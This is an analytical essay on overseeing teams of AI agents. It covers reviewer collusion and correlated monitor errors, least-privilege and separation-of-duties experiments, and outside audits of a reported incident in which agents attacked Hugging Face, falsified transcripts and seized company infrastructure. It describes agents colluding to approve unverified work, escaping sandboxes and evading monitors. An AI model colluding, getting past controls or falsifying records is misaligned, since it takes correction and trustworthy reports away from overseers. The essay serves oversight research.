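Copies of one model make the problem worse. Two honest coders score 2/3 each on average, but two that always report "nothing wrong" score 7/9 each, and the overseer releases every faulty system. Two independent, self-interested coders wouldn't both continue to report "nothing wrong", because either could raise its score to 1 by reporting a fault, but copies might, because they tend to make the same choice. If the firm trains one model to play both roles and rewards it for the total score, the model's best policy is to always report "nothing wrong".

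Changing the scores can't fully solve this. As long as payments depend only on the reports, agents that act together can submit whichever pair of reports pays best, whatever they have seen. The overseer needs some evidence from outside the group, such as her own inspection of a few systems. Even honest copies may mislead her, because copies that miss the same faults will agree and score well.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging, though limited. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer scores to choose training answers for a language model that had been taught to deceive, and the model regained most of its lost accuracy. In their method, another model, the expert, estimates how one agent's answer predicts another's, so the overseer doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs. The experiment tested only whether answers were truthful, whereas the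 theorem also covers what agents do afterwards.

Bergemann and colleagues also tie each agent's reward to the difference between its action and another's. If two agents have opposite biases and the overseer knows how one bias relates to the other, the difference reveals both, and the rewards can correct them almost completely. If the agents were two copies with the same bias, the difference between their actions would not reveal it.

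### How much power should a biased monitor have?

An overseer might instead let a weaker AI control a stronger one. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the monitor can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but doesn't know the right action. The monitor is also biased. Suppose it prefers refunds 0.1 too high, while the agent is either unbiased or prefers refunds 0.3 too high. The table gives the overseer's average squared error, calculated from the paper's formulas.

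| What the monitor may do | Agent unbiased | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent, or replace it with a fixed refund of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which refunds the agent may pay | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards replaces the agent's bias with its own. This is worthwhile only if the agent is fairly likely to be biased. In this example, simple approval is best when the chance of bias is below about 9%, control over permitted refunds between 9% and 12%, and control over rewards above 12%.

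The overseer can do better by limiting which reward schedules the monitor can choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of schedules under which a monitor with a small bias does best by describing the agent's bias truthfully, and the agent then pays the right refund. If the monitor misdescribed the agent, the agent would sometimes take one of two absurd actions, which the monitor dislikes so much that it tells the truth. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, one of these actions is a refund of more than 1.56 times the fee. The threat works only if the agent could actually take such an action. The clinic might let an agent pay excessive refunds, but not delete patients' records.

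### Do trained models respond to incentives like this?

An AI agent has no wages to lose, so it isn't obvious what the penalty F means for one. During training, a penalty is a lower reward. A firm can make such rewards as large as it likes without paying anybody, which is why Bergemann and colleagues can assume unlimited ones. A deployed agent usually isn't learning, but the firm can still withdraw its permissions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' model over time and treats future permissions as a reward or punishment for present conduct.

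That gives an agent a reason to behave only if its choices depend on what happens to it later. A model that seeks reward only in the current episode has no such reason, and neither does an agent with nothing left to lose, like those in July 2026 that gave up their own runs because they expected to fail anyway. For such agents, F in the inspection game is zero, so the required inspection rate, g/(g + F), is 100%.

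Critics also doubt that language models maximise anything consistently enough for the theory to apply. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train and deploy these agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption may fit the agents better than it fits people. Bergemann and colleagues add that the theory can apply even to models that don't reason about their incentives. If developers retrain models whose misconduct they catch, the remaining misconduct will be the kind they don't detect, whether or not any model planned it.

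The evidence supports part of this reply. Penalties from a trained monitor reduced deception in small models, and Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about a grader changed what a model did. Neither result shows that a model weighs a penalty against its chance of being caught, as the coder in the inspection game does. A fixed inspection rate requires weaker assumptions than the equilibrium does, because violations then earn less than honest work on average, and training can teach a model to avoid them even if the model never calculates this. But training can do so only for violations that the model tries and that inspections can find.

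Training also differs from pay because it can change what the agent wants. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that most economic models treat those wants as fixed. It adds that a model may try to avoid being changed if it knows it is in training. A penalty meant to encourage honesty could then give the model another reason to hide.

Another problem is that the overseer can't set a penalty for an action she hasn't thought of. Carroll (2015) showed that a simple contract offers some protection. Suppose the overseer gives the agent 20% of the payoff, and an action she knows about would leave it 5 points after its costs. The agent will then choose an action that leaves it at least 5 points, even if it's one she doesn't know about. Its share must therefore average at least 5 points, so the payoff must average at least 25, and she keeps at least 20 on average. But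 AISI notes that the result assumes no action can severely harm the overseer. That assumption fails if the agent can sabotage the company or fake the payoff.

Deterrence may also be inadequate when a single violation can cause severe harm. In the inspection game, the equilibrium violation rate of 2% means 200 violations in 10,000 jobs. If the overseer loses a million times as much from a missed violation as from an inspection, the rate falls to one in a million, but a firm whose agents take a million such decisions should still expect about one catastrophe. The overseer can bring the rate to zero by committing to an inspection rate, provided that every agent responds to the penalty. If an agent doesn't respond, the penalty comes too late to prevent the harm.

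Bergemann and colleagues can handle such cases because their rules may give an action a reward of minus infinity, which means that the agent can't take it. In practice, the firm would have to withhold the permission or tool needed for that action, a protection that works whatever the agent wants.

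## Can the organisation be built so that less has to be seen?

Withholding permissions also reduces how much the overseer has to see. If the payments coder can't edit the refund test, the overseer doesn't need a log, a monitor or an honest witness to know that it left the test alone.

Several designs reduce how much an overseer has to see. Least privilege, a classical security rule, limits a process to the authority it needs for its present function. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents. Separation of duties prevents anyone from both proposing and approving a sensitive action. Compartmentalisation restricts each agent to the information and permissions its role requires, which extends least privilege to what the agent can read. Independent review assigns checking to agents that share neither a model nor a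 source of information with the agents they check.

| Design | A rule for the clinic team | Unseen action it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The payments coder can run the refund test but can't edit it | Rewriting the test so that it passes |
| Separation of duties | The reviewer approves one exact version of the code, and a program releases only that version | Releasing a change that nobody approved |
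| Compartmentalisation | No coder's service can open another coder's logs | Passing patients' names to an outside email company through a shared log |
| Independent review | The reviewer runs another developer's model and sees the code but not the coder's account of it | Talking the reviewer into approving a fault |

The payments coder could still write code that handles only the refunds in the test, so the overseer still has to check the code, though she no longer has to check the test.

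### Enforced limits and requested ones

Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Mainstream agents often did, especially after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. Prompt instructions helped only to a limited extent after such failures. Further training helped much more, but a trained preference for weaker tools protects the overseer only as long as the agent keeps it.

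*SkillScope* (2026) enforces the limits instead. It examines skills, add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and blocks actions that the current task doesn't require. The limits reduced the number of skills that led agents to use more authority than they needed from 95 to 13. The agents still completed all 249 test tasks, because an action stayed available to any task that required it.

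A limit on one agent achieves little if another agent will act for it. The payments coder, unable to edit the refund test, might falsely tell the planner that the test is broken and ask for a repair. Security engineers would call a planner that complied a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because the models tend to trust the requests they receive. The researchers recommend reducing permissions at each handoff and checking again, before every privileged action, what the responsible human has authorised. The planner would then need the overseer's permission to change the test, whoever asked for the change.

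### What does separating duties cost?

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured both the protection and the drawbacks of dividing work among separate components. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out the allowed actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so an agent can't change its decisions through persuasion. Each approval works once and covers one exact file. Jing added those two conditions after tests in which an attacker swapped the file after approval or reused an old approval.

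Jing treated the agent itself as the attacker and tried 117 forbidden actions in disguised form, along with 54 legitimate tasks.

| Set-up | Attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple gate that reads commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, an operating-system limit on where the agent can write, added the last 23 points of protection and all of the refusals. The refusals arose because the gate and the sandbox allowed the agent to use different folders, so making them match might recover some of the lost usefulness. The 11.1% is also a rough figure, based on 6 tasks out of 54. Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, so the zeros in the table don't include the time people would spend answering.

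The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. On the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) had an effect, but the model had predicted none of those five. In the only clear escape, the agent deleted a file on another disk volume.

Jing also tried to get the same protection through instructions alone, by telling three models to require approval before any dangerous action. The models let through 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks. Jing again counted requests for approval as granted, so the result is more relevant to an agent that can approve its own requests than to one that has to wait for a person.

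A team can end up in that position by accident. Jing cites an industry analysis in which Kovrr points out that a person can't approve their own request, but agents can do the equivalent by sending requests through one another. Suppose the payments coder approves the calendar coder's tickets and the calendar coder approves the payments coder's. Every ticket has a separate approver, but each coder has a reason to let the other's work through.

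Jing's gate avoids this because it isn't an agent and because it treats silence from the human as a refusal. But its 17 rules can only check whether a command deletes a protected file, and the clinic also needs to know whether its refunds work. That requires a reviewer that can judge code, which brings back the problem of mutual approval. Jing did not test collusion between agents.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, give further evidence for putting rules outside the agents. In their simulated mining settlement, a central ledger accepts or refuses every act. They reset the agents in the middle of tasks, replaced them all with a language model and fed them false reports. Agents that believed one false report made 5,455 invalid attempts to act on it, and the ledger refused every one. However, no agent was looking for a way round the ledger, the situation an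 overseer would most want to test.

### Artificial Organisations

Access limits can also keep reviewers independent. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system of seven agents that writes documents. The Composer writes a draft from source material. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, so it can't excuse a weak argument on the grounds that the evidence exists somewhere. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer. The other four agents deal with the user, route the work, keep the archive and shorten long message histories.

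An agent can find a document only through a function that lists documents of that type, and the Critic doesn't have the function for sources. No instruction or argument can change that. Information might still reach the Critic through feedback reports, which include the Corroborator's comments on the sources, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the Critic can access these reports.

The clinic could divide its reviews similarly, giving one reviewer the code and the test logs, and another only the tickets and the finished booking system. The second reviewer couldn't read the coder's explanation, so it would have to try a refund to find out whether refunds worked.

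In early 2026, the system completed 327 of 474 projects. The Corroborator examined 733 drafts and rejected 381 (52%) for containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's mark rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. In one project, a user asked for the main themes of a literature review but supplied only a page of search results. The Composer's first draft invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. A later draft that only listed the papers scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, and that version scored 85.

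These results are hard to interpret. The 52% is the share of drafts that one agent rejected, and nobody independently checked how many contained inventions. A reviewer that tossed a coin would also reject about half the drafts, which weakens Waites's reading of the nearly even split as a sign that the Corroborator could tell good drafts from bad. The Critic's marks were also likely to rise, because the system kept returning drafts until the mark was high enough. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether a single agent revising its own work would have improved as much.

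Waites acknowledges that the study had no controlled comparison, that every agent was a Claude 4.5 model and that a person supervised throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself. The agents had no reason to deceive one another, except to get a draft accepted. The study therefore shows that such an organisation can run, at about $0.29 in model fees per completed project, but not that the access limits made it more honest or would hold against an adversary. Waites proposes comparing the organisation with a single agent that does every job, and with a version whose access limits are only instructions to the agents.

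### What are three reviewers worth?

Suppose the clinic has three reviewers check every ticket, and each misses 20% of violations. The number of violations that all three miss depends on how correlated their errors are.

| Relation between the reviewers | Violations that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Identical errors | 20% |
| All three collude | 100% |

Small departures from independence can greatly increase the share of violations that every reviewer misses. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of violations, made up of 5% in a blind spot they all share and 15% that each misses independently of the others. About 5.4% of violations then get past all three, nearly seven times the 0.8% that would if all their errors were independent. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 5%. A small chance of collusion has a similar effect.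 If the reviewers' errors are independent but there is a 2% chance that all three collude, about 2.8% of violations get past them.

Measurements of AI judges suggest that shared blind spots are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

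n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Three reviewers as similar as these would count as about 1.7.

Using different models helps, but they still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges tend to pass wrong answers that they would have given themselves, especially when the answers come from a model by the same provider. This supports Anderson's advice to choose a monitor from a different model family. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

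These are all honest mistakes on test questions, so the studies don't measure how often reviewers would collude, but they do suggest that the overseer shouldn't expect anything close to 0.8%. She may gain more by giving the reviewers different evidence. One could read the code, another could try the booking system, and a third could compare its refunds with the payment company's list. A mistake in reading the code is unlikely to make the payment company's list wrong too, though none of these studies tested such an arrangement. Reid and colleagues also recommend hiding each agent's first answer from the others. This stops reviewers from copying one another but can't remove a blind spot they already share.

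### Measures that people use against collusion

Regulators have long broken up groups that cooperate against the public. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the regulators' methods and suggests AI versions, many of which remain proposals.

Leniency policies reward the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. An overseer could similarly spare the first agent that reports a scheme. Idowu and colleagues' AI example is a rule Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms, not an experiment with language models. They warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent might also cooperate in something harmful without representing it as collusion, so it would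 have nothing to confess.

Limiting communication makes it harder for agents to strike a deal and to check that others are keeping it. Auctioneers use sealed bids for this reason. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest fixed message formats, delayed feedback and different information for each agent. Experiments offer some support. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), about three quarters of the messages between two colluding card players contained an explicit pact, so cutting a private channel would remove something they were using to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that monitoring combined with restricted messages reduced coordination in auctions between AI agents.

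Rotation moves officials before they grow too close to the people they oversee. Cahyono tested an AI version on pairs of agents that approve each other's work. Each agent could accept the other's code only after reading the complete log of how the other had checked it. But the channel between them carried messages of 200 characters, and the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Accepting usually earned more points, and the pairs had learned to accept each other's work without the log. This is a mild form of collusion, since most of the work was sound, but both agents were breaking the rule that was supposed to make their approval meaningful.

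Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. When the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with a Gemini model. Two fresh agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. A DeepSeek model colluded every time, whether one or both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

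After the rewards stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. A 10-point penalty for accepting without the log had no significant effect, and a message explaining the violation had a large effect on only one of the three models. The clinic may therefore achieve little by replacing the reviewer if it keeps the coder and whatever made easy approval attractive.

Widening the channel to carry the complete logs worked immediately. Agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

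*PROVE* (2026) instead trains the reviewers to demand evidence. When the log couldn't get through, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted anyway fell from 65% to 1%. The trained agents still accepted without the log in 33% of verdicts when it could get through, down from 47.5%. But a reviewer that has to reject whatever it can't verify also blocks sound work.

### When does compartmentalisation do more harm than good?

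Compartmentalisation makes it harder for agents to find partners, pool what they know and check that a deal is holding. But limits on communication can also cause collusion, as in the case Cahyono studied, and can hide the whole job from agents that might have objected to it. Shen and colleagues found that agents with narrow sub-tasks ignored the ethics of the job. Compartmentalisation also scatters the evidence, and Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication could stop agents reporting a scheme and make monitoring too expensive.

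No experiment here has run the same team with and without compartmentalisation while counting both accidental and deliberate violations, so the conditions that follow are inference. Let a be the share of jobs in which innocent steps combine into something harmful, and r the chance that an agent with a full view would notice and stop it. Let c be the share of jobs in which agents would collude if they could, and b the fraction of those schemes that compartmentalisation blocks. If both kinds of violation are equally harmful, compartmentalisation helps when

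c × b > a × r

Suppose that 2% of jobs go wrong by accident, that an agent with a full view would stop half of these accidents, and that compartmentalisation would block 80% of schemes. If accidental and collusive violations are equally harmful, compartmentalisation reduces total harm only if agents would otherwise collude in more than 1.25% of jobs. If a collusive violation does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold falls to 0.125%.

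The full view should therefore be worth more when agents are mostly well behaved and the danger comes from how their work combines, as in the clinic's clash over time zones. It also helps only if somebody acts on it. In the teams Shen and colleagues studied, objectors were mostly ignored, so r may be small in similar teams, which weakens the case for showing every agent everything.

Compartmentalisation should help more when a violation is severe or irreversible, when it requires knowledge or permissions from several agents, and when the overseer can check each part of the job separately. The barriers must also actually keep the agents apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone came into contact through a shared package service. b may be low for copies of one model, which can act alike without communicating.

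The overseer can avoid some of the conflict, because barriers between agents don't have to apply to her. She can keep one tamper-evident log for the whole team and label every entry with the job it belongs to, so that she can piece each job back together. Such a log can lose records even without an adversary. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at once, it silently lost 31% of the records. Jing fixed this by adding a lock.

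She can also separate seeing from acting. The three coders would be allowed to make changes but would each have a narrow view, while a monitor would read every transcript but not be allowed to change anything. The monitor could object to a combination that no coder could see. It should report only to her, since a monitor that answered the coders could pass messages between them. It would also be a single point of failure, so she would still need to inspect some jobs herself.

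Cahyono's result suggests that reviewers should have less contact with the agents they review, without losing any evidence about the work. In the clinic team, the payments coder couldn't message the reviewer, but the reviewer could open every test log.

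## How can outsiders oversee the company that runs the agents?

The clinic team's overseer works for the firm that runs the agents, so she can open any log the firm keeps. The clinic can't, and an auditor or regulator usually has to ask the firm for access. In the notation of the first section, these outsiders see only o′ = O′(o), and the firm has a lot of influence over O′.

### Misleading without lying

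A firm can mislead outsiders by choosing which true things to show them, which economists call selective disclosure. Suppose the firm has genuine records of 20 jobs, and its agents broke a rule in 6 of them. An auditor has time to read 10. If the firm picks the records, it can hand over 10 clean ones. The chance that all 10 are clean is only about 0.5% if she picks them at random.

The firm can get a similar effect by setting the audit's scope or dates. It could ask the auditor to check whether the booking system passes its tests rather than whether patients get their refunds. Or it could start the audit period a week after the first complaint.

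A poor selection can also mislead by accident. OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave to outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack by searching for signs of intrusion. It didn't search for use of the agents' message board, so it left out most of the relevant activity, though nothing suggests it did so on purpose.

### When is silence bad news?

In 1981, the economist Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument that selective disclosure should fail. Suppose every firm has a safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A firm can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. If all firms stayed silent, clinics would assume each had the average score, 50, so every firm above 50 would gain by publishing. Clinics would then work out that the remaining silent firms average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst firms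 have nothing to gain by publishing, so clinics can assume that a silent firm has the lowest possible score.

The argument fails if clinics can't tell whether a silent firm has a score at all. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Let p be the share of firms that have no score. In equilibrium, firms that have one hide it if it is below

t = 100√p / (1 + √p)

and clinics treat every silent firm as if it had scored t. If a quarter of firms have no score, t is about 33. A third of the firms with a score then hide it, and a firm that scored 5 passes for a 33, because half of the silent firms really don't know.

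AI developers may not know what their agents have done. OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its early silence was not a sign that it was hiding the attack. Trade secrets also make silence hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping harmless details from rivals or concealing a problem. Outsiders can infer more from a company's silence once they know what the company knows, or once someone they trust has read the withheld passage and can say whether it matters.

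### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for their investigation. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes.

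OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to its package service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Those are sensible limits for studying one attack, but the investigators had no mandate to check the June 26 claim. The limits also excluded the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the earlier internet access that an internal team had noticed by late May, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

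OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, bringing the total to six days. They had about 285 transcripts on the first two visits and received an overlapping set of 1,196 on the third, for a total of about 1,300. To estimate how much was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could also check one record against another, but this method can't reveal anything missing from both, and OpenAI had supplied both records.

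The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to that model. The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the method offered no protection if those agents lied. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

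OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms of the work. It removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The investigators kept the right to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, so readers don't have to guess whether the gaps hide a major finding.

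### Was it independent?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect. She sees no reason to treat AI companies differently.

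Outsiders' dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to fix than the scope of their review. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite anyone next time. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra write that they knew a harsh report might deter other developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis.

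They nonetheless stand by their findings and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still running, shared over a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. Cotra told reporters that their view changed in big ways over the six days. The additional access was therefore useful, and a report written after the planned two days might have been misleading.

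OpenAI doesn't appear to have dictated the published findings. The investigators disagreed with the company about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they reported falsified transcripts. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the list of questions than against the answers. A reader can trust the report's account of the agents' collaboration but still learn nothing from it about whether OpenAI's fixes will work. Another developer could follow this precedent and give outside investigators an even shorter list of questions.

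### Who gets to choose the evidence?

The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much of that choice they take away from the company.

| Remedy | What outsiders can see | How the company can shape the evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent root-cause investigation | One incident in depth, including its origins in training | It can refuse, or limit the scope and data | METR has proposed it; companies decide case by case |
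| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff over a long period | It chooses the evaluators, closes off some areas and redacts | Six METR staff have access at Anthropic |
| Statutory audits | Whatever the law opens to the auditor | It depends on who picks, pays and instructs the auditor | Illinois's SB 315 takes this approach; the White House Accord is only a pledge |
| EU information powers | Documents the Commission requests, and sometimes the model | It writes the answers, but risks a fine if they mislead | The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date |
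| Protected whistleblowers | Facts that an employee thinks outsiders should know | It can limit which employees know what | California and the EU have laws, with gaps |

### Tracing an incident to its cause

METR's proposal would cover much of what the July investigation left out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every case in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

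The log might be as useful as the investigations. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in May 2026, with the help of four developers. If every company kept a list that outsiders could inspect, it would be much easier to check a company's claim that it didn't know about a problem, and outsiders could again learn something from a company's silence. But companies would have to agree to this. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained after the July incident that reporting is still voluntary. He has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and wants companies to be required to report incidents and containment failures.

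### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company day to day, with roughly an employee's access, whereas an investigation starts after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, following deployment decisions and speaking directly to staff.

The terms for outside evaluators have improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work with AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with anyone else. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section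 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact this review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

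The fullest access so far began in October 2026. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Excluding customer data is reasonable, but if that includes transcripts of customers' work, the evaluators may see little of how a team of agents like the clinic's behaves in ordinary use.

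Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. Tom's Hardware's article on the October arrangement, *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, reported that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators. But OpenAI had allowed narrower work, and METR reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal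 monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But some of the precautions under discussion would make the evaluators less useful. For example, having company employees observe the evaluators at work could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

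An AI company can also influence its evaluators through money. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This is a milder form of the earlier problem of a coder that pays its reviewer to stay silent, since an evaluator that hopes to keep its contract may stay silent without being bribed. Anthropic's managers compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners sit inside the bank, but bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them.

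### Audits and demands with legal force

A statute can take away the company's power to refuse an audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does for AI developers. How much the audit reveals then depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether she can pick the records herself and whether she can publish. The law could also require her to select records at random, which would give her the same advantage as an overseer who commits to an inspection rate. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter whose minimum conditions include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord, which leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation as one of its four measures but doesn't say how to conduct it.

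Auditors also need specific claims to check and reliable ways to check them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor today could establish that a company followed its own policy, but would find it much harder to establish that the policy was good enough.

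The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most agents. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine can also apply to selective disclosure, where a company's answer is true but incomplete.

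The Commission's powers have two weak points. The act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the July attack was unreleased, so it isn't clear how much the Commission could have asked about it. The Commission also has to know what to ask for. If it had demanded OpenAI's transcripts for June 26 to July 13, even a complete answer would have left out the message board that agents built in May.

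### Employees who know where to look

A whistleblower inside the company can correct a badly chosen scope by telling a regulator that the May records exist, which neither a fine nor a larger sample can do. The whistleblower doesn't have to hand over the records if the regulator has the power to demand them.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

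Legal protection doesn't help if no employee understands what she has seen. The OpenAI responders who came across the agents' message board in June didn't recognise its importance. They weren't hiding anything, but they would have had little to report.
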